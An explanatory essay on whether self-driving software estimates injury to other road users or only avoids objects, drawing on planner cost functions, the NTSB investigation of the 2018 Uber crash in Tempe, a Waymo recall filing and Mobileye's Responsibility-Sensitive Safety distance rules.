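# Whether self-driving software weighs injuries to other people or only avoids objects

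## How driving software chooses an action, and how to tell whether injury enters into it

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle on a given road without a human at the controls. Cars with such systems brake for pedestrians, steer round parked vans and stop for objects in the lane. A human driver brakes for a pedestrian at least partly because the car could injure that person. Software can produce the same braking in two ways. It may calculate a number that rises with how badly the collision would hurt the pedestrian, and brake because that number is high. Or it may use only shapes, positions and speeds, with a rule that keeps the car out of space another shape occupies. A bystander can't tell which method a car uses without some knowledge of how its software gets from a sensor reading to a brake command, and most companies publish little about this.

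### One planning cycle

*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) divides the usual driving software into four parts. Perception turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, prediction estimates how other road users will move, planning chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds, and control turns that plan into commands for the brakes, motor and steering. An earlier part may estimate injury, but the estimate affects the car's action only if the planner uses it.

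*QuAD* (Biswas, Casas and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner and gives its formulas, which makes the planner convenient to follow through one cycle. The team, from the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto, tested it in simulated highway traffic. The planner is a research system, so it doesn't show what any company runs on public roads.

1. The car's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, delivers a fresh sweep of the surroundings. The software combines the latest five sweeps with a detailed map of the lanes.
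2. A neural network estimates, for points on the road and moments in the next five seconds, the probability that some object will be there. Most earlier systems do this differently. A detector draws up a list of separate objects and labels each one as a car, a cyclist, a pedestrian and so on, and a predictor then gives each object a few possible future paths.
3. The software generates candidate paths for the car, each five seconds long. They include keeping to the lane, changing lane, edging sideways past something and braking hard.
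4. A cost function, which is a formula that scores each candidate path, gives every candidate a number.
5. The planner takes the path with the lowest score and the car begins to brake, steer or accelerate along it. With the next sensor reading the cycle starts again. In the Waabi tests one pass took about a quarter of a second.

In the older designs, the detector leaves anything below its confidence threshold off the object list, as Biswas and colleagues point out. This applies to people as much as to boxes, and if a person is left off, the planner has no record of them and no later step can weigh an injury to them.

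Planners also differ in how they search. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a two-step method in which motion planning finds an initial collision-free path and a separate optimisation step then makes it smooth and drivable. Whichever way a planner searches, it still has to use some formula to rank one path above another.

In QuAD that formula is a weighted sum,

$$J(\tau)=\sum_i w_i f_i(\tau),$$

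where $\tau$ is a candidate path, each $f_i$ measures one feature of it, and the weight $w_i$ sets how much the feature counts. There are terms for harsh acceleration, distance from the lane centre, crossing a solid line, exceeding the speed limit and straying from the route. Ground covered enters with a minus sign, so that standing still forever does not win. The collision term is

$$w_{\text{col}}\sum_t (T-t)\,\max_{q}\,\psi(q).$$

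For each time step $t$ of a plan with $T$ steps, the software takes the box that the car would fill and finds the point $q$ in it with the highest probability $\psi$ of holding some other object. It multiplies that probability by the number of steps left and adds up the results, so an early collision adds more to the total than a late one. The term has no input for the kind of object, its mass, or the speed at which the car would strike it. The car's speed does affect the term indirectly, because the software stretches the box to cover the ground the car travels between two steps, but this only guards against missing a collision. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) describes a more recent planner with the same general structure, a weighted sum of comfort, efficiency and safety terms.

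When collision is one cost among several, a path that makes enough progress can win despite a slightly higher collision cost. A constraint rules out any path that violates it, whatever the path's score. *Closing the Loop* (2025) gives the general form, in which the software minimises a cost subject to limits that can cover the machinery, the traffic rules and collision avoidance. Shah and colleagues put the whole of collision avoidance into a constraint. Their cost function penalises only departures from a reference route and jerky control, while the constraint requires that at every step the probability of no collision be at least $p$, a level that the designer picks. To enforce it, the software draws an ellipse around each neighbour's predicted position, large enough to contain the neighbour with probability $p$, enlarges it by the dimensions of the vehicles, and keeps the car's centre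 outside. The constraint depends on collision probability, the estimated chance that a path ends in contact with a given road user, and takes no account of what the contact would do to anyone.

### Where injury could enter

Injury can first enter into the software's choice when it labels an object. In *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, Mori, Brown and Peters (2023) point out that confusing a tree with a pole may not matter, while confusing a person with a pole may be critical. Mistaking a child for a dog may also be worse than the reverse. The usual measures of detector quality ignore these differences, so they built a hierarchy of object classes from the German traffic code and then split it further by safety. The hierarchy separates vulnerable road users (people without a vehicle body around them, such as pedestrians and cyclists) from vehicles,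 and obstacles likely to cause injury from other obstacles, based on rigidity and size.

A label from that hierarchy gives coarse information about injury only if a later part of the software uses it that way. In one of the two pipelines that Shah and colleagues compare, the movement predictor receives the class probabilities. Different kinds of road user move differently, so the label affects where the software expects each one to be, and therefore which region the car must avoid. The planner's own formulas do not include class.

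Injury can also enter through a constraint or through the score used to rank paths, and one research planner uses both. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that gives each possible collision a harm value for how badly it would injure a person, calculated from quantities such as mass and speed. The planner uses harm and collision probability to check each candidate path against a maximum acceptable risk, and it considers paths above that limit only when none is below it. It then scores the remaining paths on risk to road users, comfort and mobility. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) also bases a planner's risk figure on expected collision severity.

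Where software learns, there is the training signal as well. Biswas and her or his co-workers did not set QuAD's weights by hand.

Training adjusts the weights until an expert driver's path scores better than the alternatives, with an extra margin against alternatives that collide. The margin depends only on whether a path hits an object, so training treats a collision that breaks someone's leg the same as one that dents a bumper. The expert is itself a program with full access to the simulated traffic, so the planner doesn't learn caution by imitating a human driver. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) instead describes a system that learns by trial and reward and multiplies the probability of a collision by an estimate of harm. It keeps the risk to the car separate from the risk to the other road user.

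Finally, the people who develop and monitor the car can weigh injury themselves. Under ISO 26262, an important safety standard for the electronics of road vehicles, engineers classify each hazardous event by the severity of the possible harm, by exposure to the situation, and by controllability, meaning whether the driver or someone else could still avert the harm. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2023) explains that these classes together give an integrity level, which determines the safety measures that development must include. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the driverless-taxi company's reviews before release and its monitoring afterwards, with the stated aim of reducing traffic injuries and deaths. Such work can change how a car drives without requiring the planner to contain any number for injury.

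### Risk, harm and the injury scale

In ISO 26262, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. O'Reilly's *Determining Risk in Automotive Applications* notes that engineers working to the standard estimate the two separately and don't calculate a risk value from them. But Geisslinger and colleagues multiply collision probability by a harm value, and from here on "risk" means that product.

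Multiplying probability by harm matters most when the more likely collision is the milder one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one path has a 2 per cent chance of a collision with harm value 0.6, and a second has a 10 per cent chance of a collision with harm value 0.05. The risks are 0.012 and 0.005. A planner that minimises collision probability takes the first path, while one that minimises risk takes the second, even though it is five times as likely to end in a collision.

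The automotive standards define harm as physical injury, but Salem and colleagues warn that some parties also count damage to property. Geisslinger and colleagues leave property out, and their harm value ranges from 0 (a collision that hurts nobody) to 1 (the greatest possible harm).

Researchers relate such a number to actual injuries using the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), published by the Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine (AAAM), which grades a single injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). A crash victim often has several injuries, and the highest grade among them is the person's MAIS, or maximum AIS. In January 2013 the European Commission and its high-level group on road safety agreed to define a serious injury as MAIS 3 or above (MAIS3+), according to AAAM's *Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS)*. In Dutch practice, a fracture of the skull base or the thigh-bone shaft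 is a 3, while a concussion with brief loss of consciousness is a 2, according to SWOV's *What is the official definition of a serious road injury?*

The grades rank injuries but don't measure the distance between them. *Injury Severity Scoring* cautions that the step from 1 to 2 is not the same size as the step from 4 to 5, and that the score reflects threat to life but is not a comprehensive measure of severity. It therefore makes no sense to average or add the grades, or to treat two people with grade 2 injuries as equivalent to one person with a grade 4. Geisslinger and colleagues avoid this problem by using the probability of a MAIS3+ injury as the harm value. A value of 0.3 means that about thirty of a hundred people in similar collisions would have a serious injury or worse. This measure doesn't distinguish a broken thigh from a fatal head wound, which suits their purpose because they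 decline to judge whether death or a lifelong disability is the greater harm.

For a pedestrian, the main influences on injury are the person's age, the size and type of the vehicle, and the impact speed. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) cites earlier research that found impact speed to be the most direct influence. The Munich planner uses speed but leaves out age on ethical grounds, so its injury estimate applies to people in general rather than to the particular person in the road.

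### Four questions, a cardboard box and a child

Suppose an empty cardboard box lies in a car's lane one day and a child stands in the same spot on another, and that for any path the car might take, the estimated chance of a collision is the same on both days. Whether injury affects what the car does depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Does a quantity in the software vary with severity of injury?
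2. Is it the other person's injury?
3. Does it change what the car does?
4. Can anyone check it against real injuries?

A planner that doesn't account for injury can brake for both a cardboard box and a child, since QuAD's collision term would give them identical scores. A planner that calculates harm can also brake for both, because braking on an empty road carries little penalty, and a general penalty for driving into occupied space may be enough to make the car stop for the box.

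Suppose instead that the car brakes harder for the child. This seems to be better evidence that the software weighs injury, but there are other possible explanations. Children move erratically, as Mori and colleagues note, and a predictor that has the label "child" may spread its forecast over more of the road, which enlarges the region the car must avoid. The car might give a dog the same extra room. Traffic law may also explain the difference, since the German code requires drivers to let pedestrians cross at a crossing but doesn't require this for wild animals. The example fixes the collision probability at the same value to rule out the explanation from erratic movement. An observer on a real street can't do this, because the probabilities are inside the software. The evidence has to come from the formulas, the code or the company's records, and it has to show a quantity that differs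 between box and child because the injuries differ.

A quantity that varies with the severity of injury might still measure only injury to the car's own passengers. Mori and colleagues point out that hitting a solid obstacle can injure them, and that the severity depends on the type of obstacle. A number for that danger would be high for a concrete pillar but low for a cardboard box or a child, because a child is light and soft compared with a car. Geisslinger and colleagues programmed something close to this for comparison, a "selfish" planner that minimises the risk to the automated car and leaves out the risk to everyone else.

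Driving software can estimate the child's injury without using the estimate to choose an action. Biswas and colleagues describe earlier driving networks that learn extra outputs during training which the planner does not use on the road. If one of those outputs were an injury estimate, it could be low for the box and high for the child while the car braked identically for both. An estimate that the car stores for engineers to read after a crash could also have no effect on the braking. To show that an estimate affects the chosen path, someone has to change it, leave everything else alone, and find that the path changes in at least some situations.

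The harm value also needs to be checked against real injuries, because otherwise nothing establishes what it measures. A programmer could type in 0 for boxes and 1 for children and let the planner use those numbers. The value would differ between a box and a child, be assigned to the child, and affect braking, but it could just as well be a ranking of things to avoid or a guess at legal liability. A harm value defined as the probability of a serious injury (MAIS3+) can be tested. If the software assigns 0.3 to a class of collisions and 60 out of 100 victims turn out to have serious injuries, the value is wrong. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted their harm model to the Crash Report Sampling System, a set of crash records from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

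Injury records also have gaps. The injury grade is based on diagnoses, and the European Commission lists three ways to obtain MAIS3+ figures: linking police and hospital records, using hospital data alone, or correcting police figures with a factor from hospital samples. In *Serious injury data*, written for the Commission, Whitten (2025) reports that over half of EU member states supply MAIS3+ figures every year, while 24 of 27 report serious injuries from police data. National totals also omit the impact speed and angle of each crash, which would be needed to test a harm value.

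A number that passes on all four counts is an estimate of someone's injury that the software uses to choose the car's actions. Philosophers of representation disagree about whether such a number is about that person in any richer sense, but the four questions can be answered without settling that dispute.

### Explicit and implicit

Software can reduce injuries without an explicit variable for injury. Designers may tune its behaviour, or training data may shape it, so that fewer people get hurt. Geisslinger and colleagues write that motion planning distributes risk among road users "at least implicitly or even explicitly". Their example of the implicit kind is an urban speed limit, which balances acceptable risk against the flow of traffic without any driver having to calculate either. Salem and colleagues criticise the engineering standard ISO 26262 for leaving risk implicit in a similar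 way. It prescribes measures that practice has shown to be adequate without stating how much risk each one removes, and they want those amounts stated.

QuAD shows how this can happen inside a planner. It penalises driving above the speed limit, and the penalty grows with the square of the excess speed. Slower impacts cause milder injuries, but the penalty depends only on the car's speed and the posted limit. The collision term may have a similar side effect. It penalises early collisions more heavily, so it favours paths that delay an unavoidable impact, and a car that delays an impact by braking also strikes more gently. This is an inference from the formula; Biswas and colleagues do not claim it.

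Implicit tuning makes the person in the road safer, but it doesn't give the software a quantity that varies with injury, and that can affect how the car behaves. Suppose a car can't avoid a collision and must choose between one at 15 km/h and one at 40 km/h, both equally likely and at the same moment. A planner with an explicit harm value can distinguish them directly. A planner without one favours the slower collision only if some other term, such as comfort or the speed limit, happens to favour it, and comfort favours the faster collision when the slower one requires harsh braking. The distinction is harder to draw for networks that map sensor data straight to a path, because they may have no labelled variables to inspect.

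### What secrecy leaves open

Researchers published the formulas above. For cars that carry paying passengers, the public mostly has safety reports, patents, regulators' files and crash investigations, none of which fully describes the planner. A company's software may therefore include a harm value even if no public document describes one.

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car without passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software in 672 vehicles and had to explain the defect to NHTSA. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists the conditions under which such a collision could occur. The pole had to stand within the road where the map showed no hard edge, and in the car's intended path, with nothing else nearby that the car would avoid. The perception system also had to have "assigned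 a low damage score to the object".

Waymo disclosed in a defect report about a pole that its software on public roads gave objects a damage score, which appears to have affected whether the car avoided them. This is not enough to conclude that the software assigns a value to harm, because Waymo did not explain in the filing how the software computes the score or whether the damage is to the car, its passengers or whatever the car hits. The company also did not state whether pedestrians receive a damage score.

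## The Uber test car in Tempe and the pedestrian it tracked as an object

After a fatal crash, investigators can obtain records that a company would otherwise keep private. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system and supervised by an operator at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's data for the trip. Its final report describes in words how the software labelled objects, predicted their movements and responded in an emergency, but doesn't give the cost function that the planner used in ordinary driving.

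### How each new label erased the path

Uber's software labelled each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other" (unknown). It predicted each object's path from a goal typical of its label and from its tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already detected it. The usual goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was to continue along the lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history and started again. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

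Herzberg was crossing from the car's left to its right, and the car was in the right-hand lane. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
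| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

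The car's sensors detected the pedestrian in time, about 350 feet (107 metres) away, but the software never predicted that she would cross. Each time the software changed its label for her, it treated her as a new object with no past movement. Even when a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software predicted that she would move along the lane, because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles. *What's my role?* (Ryan, 2024), an analysis of who was responsible for what in the crash, traces the missing collision warning to this loss of path information.

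At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of the pedestrian. It was treating her as stationary, but she was walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked.

By then the car had begun to slow down, but only because its route included a right turn at the next intersection. It had generated the plan to slow for that turn 3.6 seconds before impact. A bystander could easily have mistaken the slowing for a reaction to the woman in the road.

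Labeling the pedestrian correctly would have helped only partly. The software assigned goals based on what each class of object typically does, and it gave pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a person's observed speed and direction, but only while it kept detecting that person as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes the missing goal to a design that didn't consider jaywalking. Uber had reason to expect jaywalkers. Its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they met people crossing outside crosswalks, and it trained them for such encounters. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* claims that the software couldn't label anyone a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The NTSB's final report contradicts that, since it describes how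 the software predicted paths for pedestrians who weren't near one.

The NTSB's account describes how an object's label affected the path the software predicted for it, but doesn't connect the label to how badly a collision would hurt anyone. The software was also least cautious around objects labeled "other", although an unidentified object might well be a person.

### One second without braking

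The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would require a deceleration above 7 m/s² (0.71 g), or one that builds up faster than 5 m/s³. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake harder than 0.71 g, at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road.

In an emergency, the system began what Uber called action suppression, withholding braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The delay was also meant to give the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. (IEEE Spectrum reports that it did, which again conflicts with the NTSB's findings.) Based on its recorded speeds, the car travelled nearly 19 metres during that second.

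The alert sounded when suppression ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, and the system started a plan to slow down gradually. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. Because of a communication delay in the system, the NTSB couldn't tell whether the planned slowdown had begun by then. The car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

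### Braking to avoid and braking to soften

If the hazard remained after the one-second delay and the operator hadn't acted, the software was designed to check whether braking within Uber's two limits could still prevent the collision, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation. If it could, the car would brake as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, the car would sound the alert and slow gradually. The NTSB's final report adds that Uber had not designed the system to "apply maximum braking only to lessen the severity of a collision".

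This rule is the clearest sign in the Tempe records that severity played no part in the car's emergency response. Ordinary braking doesn't reveal whether a car weighs injury, as in the case of the cardboard box and the child, but braking before an unavoidable collision can. The car then hits the person whether it brakes hard or gently, and the main difference for that person is the impact speed. Software designed to reduce impact speed would brake hard unless some other drawback outweighed the benefit. Uber's software slowed the car gently. It would have done so even if the permitted braking could have cut the impact speed from 40 mph to 3 mph, because the car would still have hit the person. Goodall (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, notes that a car in this position can still select the path with the least damage, but Uber's emergency rule made no such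 comparison.

The timeline counts against blaming the lack of hard braking on the software's failure to recognise a person. For the last 1.2 seconds, the software labelled the object a "bicycle", which normally implies a vulnerable road user, and placed it directly in front of the car. The NTSB describes a test for hard braking that used only the deceleration required and how fast it had to build up. The car would therefore have responded the same way to a correctly labelled pedestrian or a cardboard box in the same spot at the same moment.

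The rule is evidence of how Uber designed the software, but it probably made almost no difference to Herzberg. It took effect 0.2 seconds before impact, and under Uber's limits full braking needed 1.4 seconds to build up, so hard braking at that point would have taken less than 1 mph off the car's speed. The preceding second, when the software suppressed braking, mattered more. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking from 1.2 seconds before impact, within the same limits, would have reduced the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph.

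This case is also evidence only about emergencies. Uber's planner may have had a penalty for driving fast near people in ordinary traffic, but the NTSB's description doesn't show whether it did. Such a penalty would not have changed what the car did once the emergency rule applied.

### False alarms and the human operator

Uber told investigators that it suppressed braking because of false alarms, in which the system detects a hazard that isn't there and the car makes an unnecessary extreme manoeuvre. This is a reasonable worry in an unfinished system, and the NTSB accepted that a momentary delay could make technical sense. Braking hard for no reason can itself hurt people, such as those in the car behind. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't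 connect those crashes with false alarms, but Uber's engineers may well have had injuries in mind when they limited the braking.

False alarms explain the one-second delay better than they explain the rule that followed it. After the delay, the car braked as hard as it could only if this would prevent the collision. If the detection was reliable enough to justify hard braking in that case, it's hard to see why it wasn't when braking could only soften the impact. One possible reason is that objects that appear too late to avoid are more often false detections. Another is that softening an impact is worth less than preventing one, and so doesn't justify the same risk of braking for nothing. The NTSB doesn't report either as Uber's reason. The second would at least be a judgement about injury, but the engineers would have made it once, for all cases, and treated a softer impact as having no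 benefit.

The blog post *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality* (2018) argues that even if false alarms rule out emergency braking at longer range, few remain very close to an object, so the car should brake there. Volvo had equipped the XC90 with automatic emergency braking that could avoid collisions with pedestrians or reduce their force, but Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving. Uber and Volvo regarded the two systems as incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Fortune (2018), reporting on the NTSB's preliminary findings, gives Uber's reason at the time as reducing "the potential for erratic behavior".

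Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, in 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 and struck her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, and Volvo was testing its own system. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, independently replicated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

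Uber's other defence is that the car was never supposed to handle emergencies alone. The operator was the main safeguard, and she could have braked to soften an impact even though the software wouldn't. *Uber declares itself devoted to safety* (2018), a post critical of the company, accepts that nobody has a perfect car and that public safety during testing depends on the safety drivers. It therefore faults Uber for not building a system to alert an inattentive driver.

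NTSB's case summary, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, gives the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. The phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

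The NTSB also held Uber responsible for how it relied on the operator. Research on automation consistently finds that people are very poor at watching for rare failures. Uber had nevertheless cut the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash, and its supervisors rarely reviewed the videos of operators. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) adds that the operator believed an automatic braking system was running when Uber had disabled it.

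Uber may have left severity out of the software because it relied on an operator. But that explanation fits the rule badly, because the choice between hard braking and a gradual slowdown arose only after the operator had been given one second to act and had not. By then, only the software could have made the impact less severe.

### What Uber changed afterwards

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. By then it had changed the software considerably:

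- The software kept an object's tracking history when the label changed.
- It could give a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it braked hard even when this could only soften the collision.
- Deceleration could build up four times as fast, at 20 m/s³.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on while Uber's system drove.

Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a version of the software from September 2018. According to the company, the new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at about 88 metres, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, which would have prevented the crash. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression. This weakens its original case for the suppression only a little, because a loop driven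 at 25 mph is a much easier test than a 45 mph road at night.

Nearly all of these changes improve detection, prediction or braking. The decision to brake hard when the car can't prevent a collision is different, because Uber's engineers meant it to make the collision less severe. But they did this with a fixed rule, and the NTSB describes no estimate of injury behind it. According to that description, any imminent collision triggers the braking, whether the car is about to hit a person or a concrete pillar, and the software can't compare two impacts and choose the milder one. The 25 mph limit also makes injuries milder, but the company set that limit outside the planner.

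In the following years, Uber's researchers published planners that they had tested on recorded or simulated driving, so the papers don't show what the test cars ran. *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Sadat, Ren and colleagues, 2019) describes a planner that gives a path a penalty of 1 for overlapping any obstacle, weighted by the probability of the movement that would put the obstacle there. This term doesn't distinguish a person from a box, or an impact at 10 mph from one at 40. Other terms penalise passing too close, more heavily at higher speed. Because pedestrians are vulnerable, the planner also places a stopping point before them and penalises paths that go beyond it, so that it can't gain by driving round them.

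*Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2020) is the first of these papers to mention severity. Its training resembles QuAD's, with a human driver as the expert, but the penalty for an unsafe alternative path "accounts for collisions and their severity", so a severe collision can affect the planner's weights more than a slight one. Severity here could mean impact speed or how far two shapes overlap, and neither estimates injury unless someone relates it to injuries. *LookOut* (2021), a later research planner, calculates its collision penalty separately for each class of road user. That would allow a designer, or the training, to penalize hitting a pedestrian more than hitting a car, but a penalty based on class alone would be the same at walking pace as at 39 mph.

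## Mobileye's distance rule and Google's table of penalties

A car that always stops in time injures nobody, even if its software can't tell a serious injury from a slight one. Mobileye, which develops automated driving technology, built a safety model around this idea. The model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), defines how much room a car must leave around other road users, how it must respond when it has too little, and who is responsible if a collision follows (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*).

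### The minimum distance

The simplest case in RSS is one car following another in a single lane. The rear car must leave enough room to stop even if the front car suddenly brakes. The smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right]_+$$

where

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars;
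- $\rho$ is the response time, which passes before the rear car starts to brake;
- $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ is the most that the rear car might accelerate during that time;
- $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ is the weakest braking that the rear car may then apply;
- $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ is the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front car;
- $[\;]_+$ means that a negative result counts as zero.

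The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance.

Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) towards a pedestrian standing in a residential street. The pedestrian's speed is zero, so the last term disappears. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the car's parameters, so the values here are only assumptions: a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s² and braking of at least 6 m/s².

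1. During the response time the car covers 6.9 metres at its current speed and another 0.25 metres by accelerating. It is then travelling at 14.9 m/s.
2. Braking from that speed at 6 m/s² takes 18.5 metres, which brings the total to 25.7 metres.
3. The pedestrian might start walking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for this with half a second of acceleration at 2 m/s², followed by slowing at the same rate, which adds 50 centimetres.

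The car must therefore be at least 26.2 metres away. If its guaranteed braking is only 4 m/s², the minimum distance grows to about 35 metres.

RSS calls it a dangerous situation when a car is closer than the minimum distance. Once the response time is over, the car must brake at the minimum braking rate or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always responds this way never hits the car in front, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. They extend the rules to sideways movement, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views, and prove that no collisions can occur if every road user follows them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a later proof that the rules prevent collisions, which was built in theorem-proving software and covers distances along the direction of travel.

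### What happens when a collision is unavoidable

Every quantity in the formula is a speed, a time or an acceleration, so how easily a car could injure the pedestrian has no effect on the distance. With the same assumptions, the car would have to stay 25.7 metres from a parked van and 26.2 metres from the pedestrian. The extra half metre allows for the pedestrian moving, and would be the same for a dog that could accelerate equally fast.

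The formula's minimum distance grows with speed because a faster car needs more room to stop. At 30 km/h it is only about 12 metres. Speed also has a large effect on injury, but the formula would give the same distances if a collision at 50 km/h were harmless.

The lack of any measure of injury matters once the car can no longer stop in time. Suppose the software first detects the pedestrian 15 metres ahead while the car is travelling at 50 km/h. If the car starts braking half a second later, it hits the person at about 35 km/h when braking at 6 m/s², or about 25 km/h when braking at 9 m/s². Both responses comply with RSS, since the car brakes at least as hard as the minimum in each case.

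RSS does demand more than the minimum when this would help avoid a crash. One of its five basic rules is that a driver who can avoid an accident without causing another must do so. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define an evasive manoeuvre as one after which the two road users have not collided, so the rule doesn't require harder braking that would only make the impact milder.

The definitions seem to require even less when a pedestrian steps out in front of a car that has right of way. The car may drive on normally unless an evasive manoeuvre would prevent the collision. Read literally, the definitions don't require it to brake if it is going to hit the person anyway. Uber's emergency rule in Tempe had a similar gap, but that rule determined what the car did, whereas RSS only sets a minimum. A company could add software that brakes as hard as possible before any impact.

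### Right of way and blame

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present RSS as an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Under RSS, a road user is responsible for an accident if they did not respond to a dangerous situation as the rules require. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a formal logic of obligation and permission, describes it as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. Both concern how the car drives. A pedestrian's broken leg can be the car's fault or the pedestrian's own, depending on who had priority and how far away the car was.

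For pedestrians, the model adjusts the parameters and adds likely routes and priorities. People on a residential street have priority over cars. On a road with a pavement, drivers may assume that a person on the pavement will stay there. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may keep to its normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian". If the pedestrian steps out while the car still has room to stop, the car must brake, even though it has priority. If the pedestrian steps out when the car no longer has room to stop, the car is not responsible for hitting them.

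In another example, a pedestrian runs along a residential road at 10 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that a car should not enter the runner's path less than about 15 metres ahead, although their own formula gives only about 5 metres with the parameters they cite. If a car enters farther ahead than that and the runner fails to stop, the runner is responsible for the collision under their rule.

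The Uber car would probably have been responsible for the crash in Tempe under these rules. Elaine Herzberg did not have priority, but she was already crossing when the car's sensors detected her 107 metres away. At the car's speed, and with the parameters assumed above, the minimum distance would have been under 50 metres. The car therefore had room to stop, and the rules would have required it to. A check based on RSS might still have failed to trigger braking, because it would have relied on the same software that kept placing her outside the car's path.

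RSS leaves out severity, which matters in the case of the waiting pedestrian. The person has a small chance of stepping out anyway, and the injury would be much worse at 50 km/h than at 30. A planner that multiplied probability by harm could slow down a little for that reason. RSS doesn't require this, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also want cars to keep traffic moving. They fear that overly defensive driving would confuse other drivers and block roads.

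Regulators could take injury into account when they choose the parameters. They might, for example, require cars near schools to assume that children accelerate faster or that the road has less grip. That would lengthen the distances and protect children, but the regulators would be making the judgement about injury, and the software would still calculate only a distance.

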